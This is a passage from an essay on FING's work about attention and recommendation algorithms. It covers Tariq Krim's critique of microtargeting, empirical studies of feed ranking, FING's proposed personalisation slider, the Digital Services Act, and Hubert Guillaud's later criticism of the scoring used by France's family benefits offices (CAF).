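In an interview in the same chapter, Tariq Krim discusses microtargeting, which FING defines as collecting data on people as they browse in order to show them personalised content, from advertisements to news articles. Krim says that advertisers used to buy space much as they did in magazines, until they found that people's "intentions" were worth money, and that platforms had to get inside people's heads to learn them. He thinks this changes how people behave, because platforms then show them only content likely to make them react, and shocking content works best. He thinks this harms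 democracy, since angry or depressed people vote differently, and mentions Brexit, the United States and Brazil. A ban on political targeting would not satisfy him, because content on any subject can make people angry or depressed.

Krim also objects to algorithmic amplification, through which a subject nobody was discussing becomes a national debate before anyone can respond. A campaign that microtargets Paul and Amina sends them different messages, and neither knows what the other was told, whereas a platform that amplifies a post shows it to both of them, along with everyone else. The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, restrict the use of personal data to target political advertisements but do not cover how platforms rank ordinary posts.

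Krim may also overestimate the value of intimate knowledge. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues found that matching a message to one characteristic of the recipient could make it more persuasive, but that using further characteristics brought no additional gain.

Experiments have given only moderate support to the idea of the filter bubble. *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, found that the median American Facebook user got about half of what they saw from sources that shared their politics and about 15 per cent from the other side, so feeds were imbalanced but not sealed off from opposing views. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers cut like-minded content by about a third for some of the 23,377 participants. Those participants'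 political attitudes did not measurably change, although three months may be too short to undo the effects of years.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues did find a political effect on X (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). In 2023, they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current issues. Those who switched away from it did not become less conservative, apparently because they kept following the activist accounts they had discovered through it. Neither switch significantly changed how hostile people felt towards the other party.

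Other research on the platform supports Krim's point about shock. Smitha Milli and colleagues found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025) that Twitter's ranking showed users more angry posts attacking political opponents than a chronological feed did. In *L'algorithme de X se nourrit de « ragebait »*, the French technology site Developpez.com describes another study in which researchers found that X put engagement ahead of almost everything else and showed some users more provocative posts.

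This complicates FING's account. If people react most to what angers them, a system built to produce reactions will often show them the other side at its worst. Paul would then see many opinions he disagrees with but still get a distorted picture of the people who hold them.

### A slider from 0 to 100 per cent

FING proposes European rules that would force platforms to let users adjust the personalisation algorithms. Users would have a slider to set the filtering of information anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The proposal covers social networks such as Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, as well as Netflix and several music services. FING expects the slider to give people a broader and more representative view of what is on the internet.

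It also hopes to "responsabiliser" users, which is surprising after its complaint that screen-time tools leave people to adapt to the platforms. The philosopher Anne Alombert (2024) takes up the same problem in a note for CNNum, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, where she asks whether it is reasonable to control what citizens do without first trying to limit the power of platforms. The slider would limit that power a little, because companies would have to provide it, but Paul would still have to find and move it.

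FING does not explain what the percentages would measure. As an illustration, suppose Paul's app ranked posts with a formula much simpler than any real platform's:

score = w × predicted reaction + (1 − w) × recency

The slider sets w, which ranges from 0 to 1, as do the two other quantities. Post A is a furious argument about cyclists from yesterday, post B is a friend's holiday photo from this afternoon, and post C is a notice posted a few minutes ago that Paul's street will close tomorrow.

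| Post | Predicted reaction | Recency | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With the slider at 100 per cent, Paul sees the posts in the order A, B, C. At 50 per cent the order is B, A, C, and at 0 per cent it is C, B, A. Paul could move the slider from 100 to 60 without changing the order, but between 60 and 30 the order changes three times, so he might reasonably conclude that the slider was broken.

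Even "0 per cent" needs a rule for ordering items. Here the newest posts come first, which favours accounts that post often, so a page that posts every ten minutes would soon push the notice about Paul's street down the feed. Netflix would have to order films alphabetically, by popularity or by an editor's taste, and each choice would favour some films over others. A chronological feed also wouldn't give Paul the representative view that FING wants if it contained only accounts he already follows.

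In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues tested chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American campaign. Users given these feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. They also spent much less time on both platforms, which gives companies a commercial reason to make a chronological setting hard to find.

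### Gobo and the Digital Services Act

FING points to a working example, the prototype Gobo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gobo gathered posts from a user's social networks and let the user filter them with sliders, including ones for how serious, rude or widely shared the posts should be. Users could also see what the filters had removed. The sliders were easier to understand than a single percentage because each referred to a quality that people could recognise in a post. But an outside tool can only sort what platforms let it collect, which is a good argument for placing the duty on the platforms, as FING wanted.

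The European Union did that in 2022 with the Digital Services Act, which has several rules on design, including one against manipulative interfaces. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommendation systems and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling.

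Article 38 therefore gives Paul something like a switch, whereas FING proposed a slider. Netflix does not have to provide one because it is not an online platform under the act. The switch also addresses only part of Krim's concern, since a platform can stop personalising its recommendations and still amplify some content. If the app replaced Paul's predicted reaction with the average reaction of all its users, it would no longer be profiling him, but it could still put the argument about cyclists first.

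The switch works only if the app keeps the user's choice. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Facebook and Instagram users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. According to Begeek's *Algorithme*, Meta extended Instagram's recommendation settings to the main feed in June 2026, but people still could not use them to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Paul can thus tell Instagram which subjects he likes, which helps it predict his reactions, but he cannot tell it that he would rather hear from his friends.

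FING's slider resembles these rules but is not known to be their source. Others in France were working on regulating platforms at the same time. The computer scientist Serge Abiteboul told the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into TikTok that a report submitted in 2019 had, in a way, prefigured the Digital Services Act. FING published its proposal after that report, in January 2020.

### Guillaud after the project

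When Souveraine Tech asked him about attention in 2022, Guillaud said that commercial competition always degrades content, favouring whatever is loudest, most shocking and most divisive. Krim and FING held similar views, but Guillaud proposed a different remedy. He doubted that the law could sensibly set how long people spend on TikTok or how fast television programmes cut between shots. He preferred to improve the diversity and quality of what people watch, and to fund more complex and respectful media. He wanted regulators to concentrate on captive audiences, such as drivers who have to watch advertisements on petrol pump screens.

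Funding better programmes would do little good if platforms ranked them too low for people to find. A documentary that people watch quietly to the end may provoke fewer comments than a quarrel, so a platform would have to value something other than reactions before it showed the documentary to many people. Guillaud did not discuss this difficulty, though FING's slider might have helped him address it.

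Elsewhere in the interview, Guillaud discussed automation at the CAF, the French family benefits offices, which used it to help carry out 32 million checks in 2020. He said the offices gave families risk scores that mainly targeted the poorest, without telling them their scores or how the offices had calculated them. A change in income of €50 or €100 could trigger a check. In three-quarters of the cases observed by the association Changer de Cap, the family then temporarily lost all its benefits, not just the one under review.

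Such systems are central to Guillaud's book *Les algorithmes contre la société* ("algorithms against society"), published by La Fabrique in 2025. He examines the calculations that administrations, universities and employers use to check, rank and select people. As its title suggests, the book is concerned with harm to society as a whole, whereas FING's attention project focused on the individual user.

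On his site "Dans les algorithmes", Guillaud has continued to connect ranking with money. In *Dans le capitalisme des mots*, a review of a book by the researcher Frédéric Kaplan, Guillaud (2026) describes how Google first ranked pages by their words and then auctioned advertising on those words. He sees AI companies as extending the same business by taking possession of people's language and selling it back to them. The business model remains his main explanation, but he applies it well beyond attention.

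His politics have also become sharper. In *IA : un conflit de classe*, Guillaud (2026) argues that attitudes to AI increasingly follow class, with supporters at the top and opponents lower down. He admits that his reading of the world is "a little binary". A month earlier, in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) had praised the essayist Irénée Régnauld for avoiding simple oppositions, saying his book helps readers get past the powerlessness that both enthusiasts and opponents of technology encourage. The class argument can fairly be criticised for relying on a simple opposition, since it has little room for the engineers whom FING found eager to change course.

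### How far the project anticipated the book

The attention project and Guillaud's later criticism both start from the view that people put choices and intentions into digital systems, and both explain those choices by business models. Guillaud also shares FING's doubts about individual remedies. In 2022 he described managing one's connection time as a personal "micro-detox" that distracts people from asking together what society should digitise. The title of FING's second article refers to responsibility that nobody is made to take. Guillaud returns to this problem in his 2026 article on class, where he writes in a heading that responsibility for what AI produces is distributed inversely to social position.

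But the criticism has moved from users of a product to people whom a welfare office scores. A company tries to keep Paul scrolling, but he can close the app. A mother whose benefits the CAF has suspended cannot take her case to a competitor, and a better-designed interface would do little for her if her score stayed the same. Guillaud's rule that political answers should come before technical ones is therefore more convincing for welfare than for feeds, where a redesigned notification or a different ranking can make a noticeable difference.

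For this part of his criticism, other work at FING is a likelier source. In the "democratic" chapter of the #RESET report, FING already listed behavioural scoring in China, Facebook's scores for the reliability of profiles, and commercial profiling, and it warned of unequal power between individuals and suppliers. The same chapter presents the NosSystèmes programme, which set out to make technical systems more legible, fair and symmetrical through five levers:

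- responsibility through mediation, meaning organised dialogue between systems and society
- explicability, so that a system signals its presence and people can understand it
- playability, or learning how a system works by interacting with it
- symmetry, which FING describes as a move towards equal treatment
- justiciability, which FING links with open science and good practice in openness and sharing

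The levers suit both kinds of system. With explicability, Paul would learn why the argument about cyclists came first, and the slider is a good example of playability. For the mother, explicability would mean learning her score and the reasons for it. Playability might mean a simulator showing whether an extra €100 of income would trigger a check, and mediation would give her someone with whom to dispute the score. None of this requires anyone to capture her attention, so NosSystèmes could address the CAF score, which an analysis of persuasive design could not.

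NosSystèmes still differs from the book in tone, because FING hoped that designers and users would improve systems through dialogue. Guillaud's reading has also changed his views, or at least given him new arguments. In the 2022 interview he relied on the researcher Kate Crawford's view that AI is an industry of power. In October 2026 he returned to Ben Green, whose earlier book on cities InternetActu had covered. *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (Guillaud, 2026) presents Green's case for turning data science into a tool for social justice, which includes moving from measures of fairness to structural changes. FING's work as a whole therefore seems to have prefigured much of the later criticism, though the attention project by itself prefigured mainly the part about intentions and business models.

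The CAF score has since shown that making a system legible can lead to conflict. In November 2023, the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net published the source code of earlier versions and showed that being unemployed or having a low income raised a family's score. In October 2024, La Quadrature and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the use of the score.
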